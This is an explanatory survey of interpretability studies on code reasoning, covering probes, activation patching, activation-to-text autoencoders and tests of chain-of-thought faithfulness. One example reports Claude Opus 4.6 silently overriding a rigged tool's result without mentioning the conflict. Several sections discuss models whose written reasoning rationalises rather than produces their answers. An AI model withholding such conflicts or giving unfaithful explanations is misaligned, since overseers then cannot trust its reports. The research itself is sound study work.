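Both versions leave `x` at 5. Based on the published counts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered roughly 42% of the loop programs and 34% of the unrolled ones correctly. This difference is much smaller than the drops Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported after partial unrolling.

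The probe found the answer at similar layers in both versions, but answers from unrolled programs later reached Readiness less often. Someone using only a probe would probably have concluded that the model handled the two versions the same way.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause in 107 pairs that, like the example, update two variables together. The two versions stayed close until layer 21, after which the loop version increasingly favoured the right digit. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Copying the feed-forward output at layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the matching unrolled run closed 82.6% of the difference in the right digit's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers.

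Part of the effect wasn't specific to the matching program. At layer 26 alone, the matching output closed 59.8% of the difference, while an output from an unrelated program closed 29.5%. The late feed-forward layers contribute to the loop's advantage in this model, but they don't explain most of the errors. In other model families, related late changes came from different parts of the network, so the finding may not apply to them.

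### When a probe misses a value the model uses

A failed probe can be just as misleading. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer on programs that only assign values to variables. Here is a shortened example:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
# c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `c`. To get the answer, 1, the model has to follow `c` to `b`, `b` to `a`, and `a` to 1, while ignoring the other chain. The actual programs had 16 assignments and needed up to four such steps. After training, the model got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

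The researchers expected the model to keep an up-to-date table of every variable. They trained linear probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes recovered only 30.87% of the values of assigned variables and the complete table 8.90% of the time. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model keeps only a rough record of the variables' values.

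Activation patching gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from `a = 1` to `a = 7`, and saved the resulting activations. They then copied one activation at a time into the original run and checked whether the model answered 7. When the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines, the number moved step by step along the right-hand sides of the assignments in the chain, mostly in layers 6 to 9. It then reached the variable in the question and finally the answer.

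The probe may have failed because the model stores each value on the line that assigns it. The probe looked for all the values together at the end of a line, where the model didn't have to collect them. This explanation is likelier than the paper's suggestion that the model tracks only the variables it needs. That suggestion can't be the full explanation, because the model processes `c = b` before it reaches the last line, which determines the variable it needs.

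Another of their results supports this reading. When they trained classifiers on the right-hand sides instead, 10 components of the activation were enough to identify the numbers. Swapping those components between two programs changed the model's answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases. A similar swap of the components that identify variable names worked in 87.08% of cases.

A failed probe rules out very little. The value may be at another token, in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The model may also reach the answer without computing the value the experimenter looked for. For example, a model that adds the even numbers of a long list in pairs can use the logic of `total` without storing most of the running sums.

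Patching also revealed a shortcut that the model's accuracy did not show. Early in training, the model learned to guess the number on the first line, which was often right, and it kept this shortcut for the rest of training. When the answer was on the first line, the model often copied the number directly to the end of the prompt in an early layer. It followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed.

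### Editing the code to test the probe

Behaviour-changing edits can test probes as well as models. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise a variable's role. In `total`, for instance, `result` is a "gatherer" because it accumulates values. Replacing `result += n` with `result = n` changes that role, because `result` then keeps only the latest value, but its name and most of the surrounding code stay the same.

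One study used ordinary program analysis to label variables in 126,926 real source files and tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Renaming the variables hardly affected the probes of the models' activations, so the probes weren't relying mainly on the names. On 1,698 pairs of original and edited code, the probes gave the original a higher score for the variable's role 81 to 88% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the code did so 75% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about a variable's behaviour that is harder to get from surface patterns, but the probes' advantage is fairly small.

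The yes-or-no decisions were much worse. At their normal thresholds, the probes still assigned the old role to 68 to 71% of the edited variables. Probing only the unedited code would not have revealed these errors, because the old roles are correct there.

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change how models write code. They pushed the activations along directions associated with a role, or removed those directions, and counted how often the role changed while the program still passed its tests. This happened only 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points more often than with random directions, and every confidence interval included zero.

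This is weak evidence that the models don't use information about roles. The main experiment took its directions from single features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. Those features were much worse than the probes at identifying roles. Writing new code may also depend on different information from reading existing code.

### Correct information beside a false explanation

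In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) deliberately made facts about code easy to read from a model's activations. They trained a small model to explain programs while training a classifier to read facts, such as an algorithm's running time, from the activations over the explanation. The training adjusted both the model and the classifier. Afterward, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time across 12 kinds of fact.

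The written explanations were fluent but described the wrong programs. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item, the model wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up with GPT-2, about 18% of the explanations gave the correct growth in running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

The model wrote false explanations because the researchers had trained it on explanations that didn't match the code, so the example is less alarming than it sounds. It still shows that a model's activations can contain correct information at the same tokens where the model writes a false explanation. Increasing the weight of the classifier's part of the training by a factor of 10,000 didn't change the prose. Finding the correct value in the activations for a sentence therefore doesn't show that the model used it to write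 the sentence.

### Turning activations into text

A probe tests only for the property its builder chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone.

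Both copies first learn from ordinary summaries of text, which gets them writing and reading readable English. Further training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

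A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how internal features affect the output, also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result. Without such checks, a correct answer after a tool call could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had relied on the tool.

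According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can't be checked against it directly. But a good reconstruction shows only that the text as a whole helped to identify the activation, not that each statement in it is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading, since those could be verified. The descriptions were often right about the topic but wrong about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a mistake can still help the reconstructor, because a Korean chronicle is close to the passage's actual subject. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

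The researchers also deleted one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Details matter in a program. A description of a model's activation as it reads `total` might read "summing the even numbers, result 6". The difference between 6 and 7 may account for a tiny part of the activation, so a reconstruction could score 0.8 without capturing it. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so if the activation contains the list and the rule, the verbalizer might do the addition itself, as a probe might.

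Even a true description doesn't show that the model used what it describes. The training rewards text that accounts for the activation, whether or not later layers use it. To test for use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Although the edit failed the other half of the time, this result is much better evidence than the reconstruction score that the model was using a plan.

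### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a related tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it through the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, at the same token $t$ or any later token $t'$:

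$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The researchers average this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a ranked list of tokens, just as the model converts its final layer into a prediction. The lens uses no labelled examples of the task, so it can't learn to run `total` as a probe might.

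The lists can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its lists contained "halfway" and "done". In another example, the lists showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading. But the lens misses a lot. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

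The lens comes closer than a probe to testing whether the model uses a value, because it measures effects on the model's output. But those effects are averages over other prompts, and they may not match what the later layers do with the activation in this prompt. The list also doesn't show where a value came from. If "6" ranked high while the model read `total`, the model might have computed it by working through the loop or copied it from an assertion a few lines above.

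## What does changing the model's activations prove?

A probe or a lens can find a value in a model's activations, but an experimenter has to change the value to learn whether the model uses it. Activation patching changes it by copying activations from one run into another. For `total`, the obvious choice is to patch between a run on the even version and a run on the odd version.

### Moving the odd version into the even one

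Suppose each prompt shows the code and then asks for the result on [1, 2, 3, 4]. The two prompts differ in one token, the digit after `==`. The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the even version and check that the model answers 6.
2. Run the odd version, check that the model answers 4, and save its activations at every layer and token.
3. Run the even version again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
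4. Let the later layers finish, and see whether the answer is now 4.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Changing the model's answer by replacing an activation shows very little if the replacement is at the very start or end of the computation. Replacing the digit's activation before the first layer is equivalent to editing the code, and replacing the last token's activation after the last layer is equivalent to inserting the answer. Patches between these points are informative. If a patch at the end of the loop, halfway through the layers, changes the answer from 6 to 4, then the activation there depends on the loop's test and affects the answer.

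Even then, the activation might carry the rule "add the odd numbers" or just the finished answer, 4. Giving the two runs different lists separates these possibilities. Suppose the odd version runs on [1, 2, 3, 4], and the experimenter patches one of its activations into the even version running on [2, 3, 5, 8]:

| Answer after the patch | What the activation probably carried |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing that changed the answer |
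| 8 | The rule, now applied to the new list |
| 6 | The old list, with the even rule still in force |
| 4 | The finished answer from the other run |
| Anything else | Unclear, since the patch may simply have disrupted the model |

One experiment in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) moved activations from a calculation that adds 10 and doubles the result into one that adds 100 and doubles. This mainly raised the probability of the first calculation's final answer, so the activations may have contained little more than that answer.

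In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very similar to the one on `total`. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In each set, one function's code matched its name and comments, a second had a changed name or comment (such as "odd" instead of "even"), and a third had changed code (such as 1 instead of 0). Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted 73 to 89% of the outputs correctly when the code matched the name and comments, but only 33 to 44% when only the code had changed. They kept only functions that misled at least one of the models, so error rates on ordinary code would probably be lower.

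They scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference between two candidate answers. If $m$ is the model's score for one candidate minus its score for the other, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole difference between the two runs. The best recovery was typically 1.01 at the changed tokens, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26, but success is least informative in these places. In the middle layers, only a few tokens had much effect, typically one per run, with a recovery of about 0.5. In one example, changing "even" to "odd" in the description had an effect that later appeared at the `0` in the code's own test, which had not changed. The model seems to have combined the description with the code at that point.

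High recovery doesn't always mean that the answer changed. Abdelsalam and colleagues included pairs whose preferences differed by as little as 0.1 in the model's scores, a difference that changes the odds between the two answers by only about 10%. Both runs also used the same input, so the middle tokens could have carried the rule or part of the answer.

### Why the answer has to reach a predicted value

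Changing the model's answer to a specific target, such as from 6 to exactly 4, is stronger evidence than the simpler test of replacing some activations and checking whether accuracy falls. Almost any damage to the activations lowers accuracy, but it is much less likely to produce the target answer by accident.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied this flip-to-target test to written reasoning. Their prompts contain facts about made-up words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that requires following a chain of two to six of these facts. The model writes down the word it reaches at each step. For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step would lead to a different word, ran the model on the changed prompt, and saved its activations where it wrote the new word. They then returned to the original run and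 replaced the activations at the original word with the saved ones. The new final answer should be the word reached by following the remaining facts from the new word.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answer moved to the predicted value |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Put the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
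| Edit the word in the reasoning text | 88.2% |

Patching at random positions is a strict baseline because it uses the same activations and the model may sometimes pick up the new word even from the wrong place. In another control, the researchers patched in a word from an unrelated question, and the model gave that word as its answer in only 1 to 15% of cases. Together, these controls make it very likely that, in most cases, Qwen3-4B took its answers from the steps it had written.

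The comparison with text editing is harder to interpret. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its reasoning, by 11.4 percentage points on matched items. In 111 cases only the text edit moved the answer to the target, and in 14 only the patch did. But patching the prompt's facts, which determine the answer, worked only 83% of the time, less often than editing them did. This suggests that patching misses some real dependence. A text edit replaces a word at every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word's activations in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to them.

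Some of the gap may still be real. It was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 points on six-step questions, and a model is more likely to be able to reach the answer without writing out its reasoning when the question is short. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its stated steps. Patches changed its answer to the target in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. Only 120 of its 250 runs were usable, because the others had a wrong answer or the wrong format. All these questions involve looking up made-up words, so the results may not hold for code, where the model has to calculate each value.

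### Tests that measure damage instead

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, reach almost the opposite result for the same model. They replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measure how much the log-probability of a reference answer falls. They compare this fall, $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$, with the fall after patching the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Leaving out the safeguards for very small values, their CoT Mediation Index at each layer is

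$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, Qwen3-4B's average index across its layers was 0.0000. The highest score among the 11 models was only 0.123.

A score of zero and a flip rate of 76.9% can both be correct. Qwen3-4B can probably answer many StrategyQA questions without its reasoning, and probably relies on the steps much more when they contain made-up facts. The index also averages over all layers, and patches in the lookup experiment stopped working by layer 20 of 36. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that the model may read its reasoning in early layers and store the result at other tokens, in which case patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer would have no effect.

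The index can also be zero when the reasoning matters a great deal, for example if patching the reasoning and patching the random tokens each lower the log-probability by 2. The results table also gives identical figures for Qwen3-0.6B and phi-2, two quite different models, which is probably a copying mistake. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a model bypasses its reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare the answer a model gives directly with the answer it gives after reasoning. They use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active at the answer position in each case. They then remove the concepts common to both from the direct run and measure the drop in the answer's probability:

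$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removing the shared concepts})$$

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of random ones. The amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop only about 8% more often than cases overall, so listing the shared concepts is no substitute for removing them and measuring the drop.

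Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning, but a model that rationalises its answers could produce one too. Suppose a model reaches the answer 6 before it writes a trace of `total`. The concepts it used to reach 6 will be active both when it answers directly and when it answers after the trace. Removing them will disrupt the answer, even though the trace contributed nothing. The test shows that the two answers depend on some of the same internal concepts, but not that the trace produced the second answer.

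### Reading the dots

Filler tokens are a good test of patching because the text at those positions has nothing to do with the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which answer some questions more accurately with filler. They transferred the information that later tokens can read at the filler positions from one run to another, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

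The researchers paired each question, such as one asking for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, with another that used the same number but a different fact. When they transplanted activations from the other question into a run with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers. It became the model's answer in 13% of cases.

The equation problems are closer to code. A prompt might define `ab = 51` and `da = 2ab - 21`, then ask for `3da - 79`. A transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs, but produced the other run's answer in only 6.4% of the pairs. This is a weak result if success requires producing the other run's answer. That answer still rose in rank from about 236th to 15th, and random damage would be unlikely to favour that number so strongly. The model could also read the original question directly, which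 limits how much a transplant at the dots can change the answer.

Stronger evidence comes from questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Researchers could often read the first number from the activations at 12 of the filler positions. Transplanting the activations at only those positions raised the other run's answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler region and 12 for the remaining 41 positions. So the positions where the number was easiest to read also affected the answer most.

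To read values without knowing the answers in advance, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to tokens at earlier layers. They subtracted the average result across examples, added up the scores over the dots, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model then guessed from this list which values the first model had been working with. This table shows how often the right intermediate values were among the top two tokens or guesses, counting only questions that the model answered correctly:

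| Task and model | Top tokens alone | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The ICML abstract for *Reading Between the Dots* gives 80 to 95% for three kinds of task. The fuller version adds the equations and gives 82 to 94%.

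The judge's own knowledge explains part of these scores. When the researchers replaced both correct atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's list with random ones, the judge still named both correctly in 39.2% of cases, presumably because it saw the elements' names and knew their numbers. The equations avoid this problem because their variable names are meaningless. The judge added almost nothing there, and the value was usually among the top two tokens anyway. That 82% is the most relevant result for code.

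The values also appeared across the layers in much the same order as without filler, but they were spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the view that filler gives a model more token positions to work in but not more layers.

### Controlling a verdict about code

Patching can also help researchers choose which part of an activation a probe should read. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models to judge their own programs, answering only Yes or No. They then tried to predict with probes whether each verdict was right. An ordinary probe read the whole activation at one layer. Another read only a six-dimensional part of it, which the researchers found by searching for directions that changed the verdict when copied from one run to another.

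The probes were trained on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested on programs in others, such as Java. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, model's own confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
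| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe on the causal part | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b, model's own confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe on the causal part | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The causal part transferred better to new languages for Qwen3-Coder, and random six-dimensional parts did much worse, but it gave no clear advantage for gpt-oss. None of the methods reliably predicted correct verdicts when Campos and colleagues moved from programming contests to practical tasks or the reverse.

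The gpt-oss results also show that directions in a model's activations can control whether it says Yes while containing little information about whether Yes is correct. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the chosen directions produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time. But a probe on those directions predicted correct verdicts in a new language no better than a probe on random directions.

A further control casts doubt on what such probes learn about code. The researchers used probes to predict whether Qwen3-Coder's program was correct. A probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.891, and a probe given the finished program scored 0.886. Both must have relied largely on how hard the problem was, because neither did much better than chance at identifying which of several programs for the same problem was correct.

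### When a patch has no effect

If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may have been somewhere else, or the model may have it in several places and need only one of them. *PatchLens*, the introduction for non-experts, draws the first conclusion. But the model might, for instance, store "add the even numbers" at the end of the loop and also check the digit after `==` again in a later layer. A patch at the end of the loop would then not change the output, even though the model might use what it had stored there in a normal run.

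Part of a model can also seem unimportant when researchers disable it, even though the model relies on it in ordinary runs, because other parts can take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes earlier research in which the parts that took over were normally inactive.

A failed patch can be hard to interpret. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), researchers copied activations from prompts that stated a constraint into prompts where the model had to consider it without being told. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the preference for the right answer over a tempting shortcut by 6.38 nats, which multiplies the odds by almost 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no effect, although a probe could read the constraint with 88% accuracy at the patched layer. The researchers conclude that the constraint doesn't control GPT-OSS-20B's decision.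 But they chose the layer where the probe worked best, which may not be where the model uses the information, and they estimated the noise in their measurement at about 3 nats. The result makes it less likely that the model uses the constraint at that layer, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several kinds of intervention. Patching part of the model should restore a behaviour, removing that part should destroy it, and the effect should hold on new prompts. Patching unrelated activations should have no effect.

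### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A patch can put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose that natural activations have two components and fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first component of (1, 0) with the second component of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that mixing components will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations.

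A patched activation that differs from natural ones is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. It can be misleading if it triggers a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use, because that part may then produce the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones, but they present this as a first step.

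*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a practical check. It measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the average $\mu$ of normal ones, taking their usual spread $\Sigma$ into account:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

By default, the library flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. The right threshold depends on the activation's number of dimensions, since a typical point from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the average. A patch that works for the right reason should also have a large effect, so the flag is only a reason to look more closely.

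Patching part of an activation is especially risky. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can seem to control an answer even though the model never uses it. To patch along a direction $v$ from run $A$ into run $B$, the experimenter changes only the component along $v$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \left(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\right) v$$

A hypothetical activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the model reads the even version of `total` and −1 when it reads the odd version, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the model would answer 4 if it became negative. The activation is therefore (1, 0) in the even run and (−1, 0) in the odd run. If the experimenter patches the odd run's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the even run, the even run's activation becomes (0, −1), and the answer changes from 6 to 4.

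The patch produced this seemingly perfect flip to target by creating a negative number where ordinary runs always have 0. The model therefore can't be using that number to tell the two versions apart. Copying the whole activation would expose the problem, because (−1, 0) leaves the answer at 6.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in real models when the models recalled facts and when they worked out which person a sentence refers to. The illusion is more likely when researchers search for directions that change the answer, as Campos and colleagues did. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed further checks. They argue that patching the main activations passed between layers is less prone to the illusion than patching activations inside a single layer.

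### When several mechanisms fit the same patches

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time usually can't test whether a patch would have the same effect after a change somewhere else. For example, a patch that raises the model's preference for an answer by 0.5 on its own might not add 0.5 after another place is changed.

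Suppose an activation $A$ carries the loop's test and a later activation $B$ carries the running sum. If the experimenter patches $A$, the model recalculates $B$ from it, and if the experimenter patches $B$, $A$ keeps its normal value. Neither experiment changes $A$ while holding $B$ at a value the experimenter chooses. Two mechanisms can therefore give the same results for every patch to one activation but different results when both are patched together.

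The direct test measures the preference $Y$ with neither, one or both places changed:

$$T = Y(A', B') - Y(A', B) - Y(A, B') + Y(A, B)$$

Each term sets both activations, and a prime marks a replacement. If changing $B$ normally adds 0.5 but adds only 0.1 after $A$ is changed, then $T = -0.4$. If $T$ is zero, changing $B$ has the same effect whether or not $A$ is changed.

Patching activations one place at a time can leave rival mechanisms open, and how many depends on the number of places. Kadu and colleagues considered every mechanism that a cubic polynomial can describe in an idealised network with linear connections. Patching one place at a time missed 30% of the dimensions of that set when there were two places and 71.4% when there were five.

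The practical effect was small in the one real case tested directly. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, can complete a sentence about two people with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, it names Mary as the recipient. For two groups of components that researchers had already linked to this task, $T$ was typically 2.6% of the later component's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. Tests on 24 new prompts also found small effects, but the planned comparison with unrelated components was inconclusive. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model running a loop.

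### Models that outsiders cannot patch

All of these methods need access to the model's activations. Outside researchers don't have that for Claude, Gemini or GPT models, so they can't check whether GPT-6 Astra runs a program the way a smaller open model does. The open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have 671 billion and a trillion parameters, but the patching experiment on Python functions used models of at most 8 billion. A model that small may depend much more on its written steps, or on a function's name, than a current frontier model does. The companies can run these tests on their own models, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish.

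### Does the test change the mechanism?

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a model may respond to an intervention by changing how it reaches its answer. The experiment would then no longer measure what the model does without the intervention.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one number in the text, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match (641). It did 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. When the model only had to copy the final total, it copied the changed total about half the time.

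These figures suggest that the model often ignores its own steps, though it may use them normally and stop relying on them once one looks wrong. When the researchers let it keep writing after an edit, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they read.

To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and forced them onto runs with an edited number. These are the results for the second addition:

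| Attention during the edited run | Next result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |

Restoring the model's normal attention made it follow the edited number more than three times as often. Copying attention from other edited runs had no such effect, so freezing the attention was not enough to cause the increase. The model followed the edited number more often with patches at layers 5 to 19 than with patches at earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the error and the model then draws its answer from elsewhere.

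On addition, GPT-OSS-20B followed text edits less often than activation patches in the middle layers. This is good evidence that text edits can underestimate how much a model relies on its steps, and it conflicts with the idea that they generally overstate reliance. On made-up facts, however, Qwen3-4B followed text edits more often than patches. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can easily detect that 611 is wrong, while a made-up word doesn't look wrong until the model checks it against the prompt.

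Interventions can still be useful despite this argument. Kang and colleagues discovered the change in attention by intervening, so a further experiment can sometimes measure the side effects of the original one. Their 73.3% isn't a clean measure of normal behaviour either, because a run that combines normal attention with a wrong number is also unnatural.

Self-correction tends to make a used step look unused, because a model that detects a mistake returns to its original answer. If a patch moves the answer from 6 to 4, self-correction can't explain the change, though a dormant pathway might. Self-correction is much less likely with a long run of `scramble` than with three-digit addition, which GPT-OSS-20B can probably do without any written steps.

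An experimenter can also avoid giving the model a mistake to detect. The odd version of `total` is an ordinary program, and nothing in it contradicts an answer of 4. But patching activations from the odd run into the even run creates a contradiction, because the code in the prompt still tests for even numbers. Patching more tokens and layers reduces the contradiction but makes the result less specific. If the experimenter replaces every activation from the changed digit onward, the run becomes the odd run, and the answer of 4 doesn't show where the model computed it.

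## How can the tests be combined to judge one unexplained gain?

Suppose we give a model a one-sentence description of what a Python program is for, along with an input, and ask what the program returns. On 400 such questions, the model answers 50% correctly without the program's code and 74% with it, but its written reasoning hardly ever mentions the code. All the numbers in this example are invented.

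The experimenter runs three more versions of the prompt on the same questions. The first contains an unrelated program of the same length. The second keeps the real program's names but replaces the function bodies with unrelated code that fills the same space. The third keeps the full code but replaces every name with a neutral one such as `var1`.

| Code in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
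| Unrelated code of equal length | 52% |
| Original names, no function bodies | 61% |
| Full code, neutral names | 69% |
| Full original code | 74% |

Unrelated code raises accuracy by 2 points, or eight questions, which could easily be chance. The remaining 22 points depend on having the right program in the prompt.

### Dividing the gain between names and logic

The 22-point gain has no unique division between the names and the logic, because the contribution of each depends on which is added first, and either order is valid. Adding the names first raises accuracy from 52% to 61%, and the logic then adds 13 points. Adding the logic first raises accuracy to 69%, a gain of 17 points, and the names then add 5.

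The two ingredients overlap. If a function that adds even numbers is called `sum_even`, a model can get the right answer from either the name or the loop, and whichever the experimenter adds first gets the credit. The size of the overlap is

$$61 + 69 - 52 - 74 = 4 \text{ points.}$$

Investors have the same problem in working out which part of a strategy earned the money. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which adding features in sequence credits one feature with the whole result and the other with nothing. A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding them. Here, averaging over the two orders credits the logic with (13 + 17)/2 = 15 points and the names with (9 + 5)/2 = 7.

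It is better to report both the 13-point and the 17-point effects than the 15-point Shapley value. Removing the function bodies from ordinary code would lower accuracy by 13 points, and the bodies raise accuracy by 17 points when the names are uninformative. No change to these prompts would make accuracy rise or fall by exactly 15 points. According to *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), the Shapley value is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an ingredient that never contributes gets nothing. But the goal here is to measure what the function bodies do, and that doesn't require a fair split.

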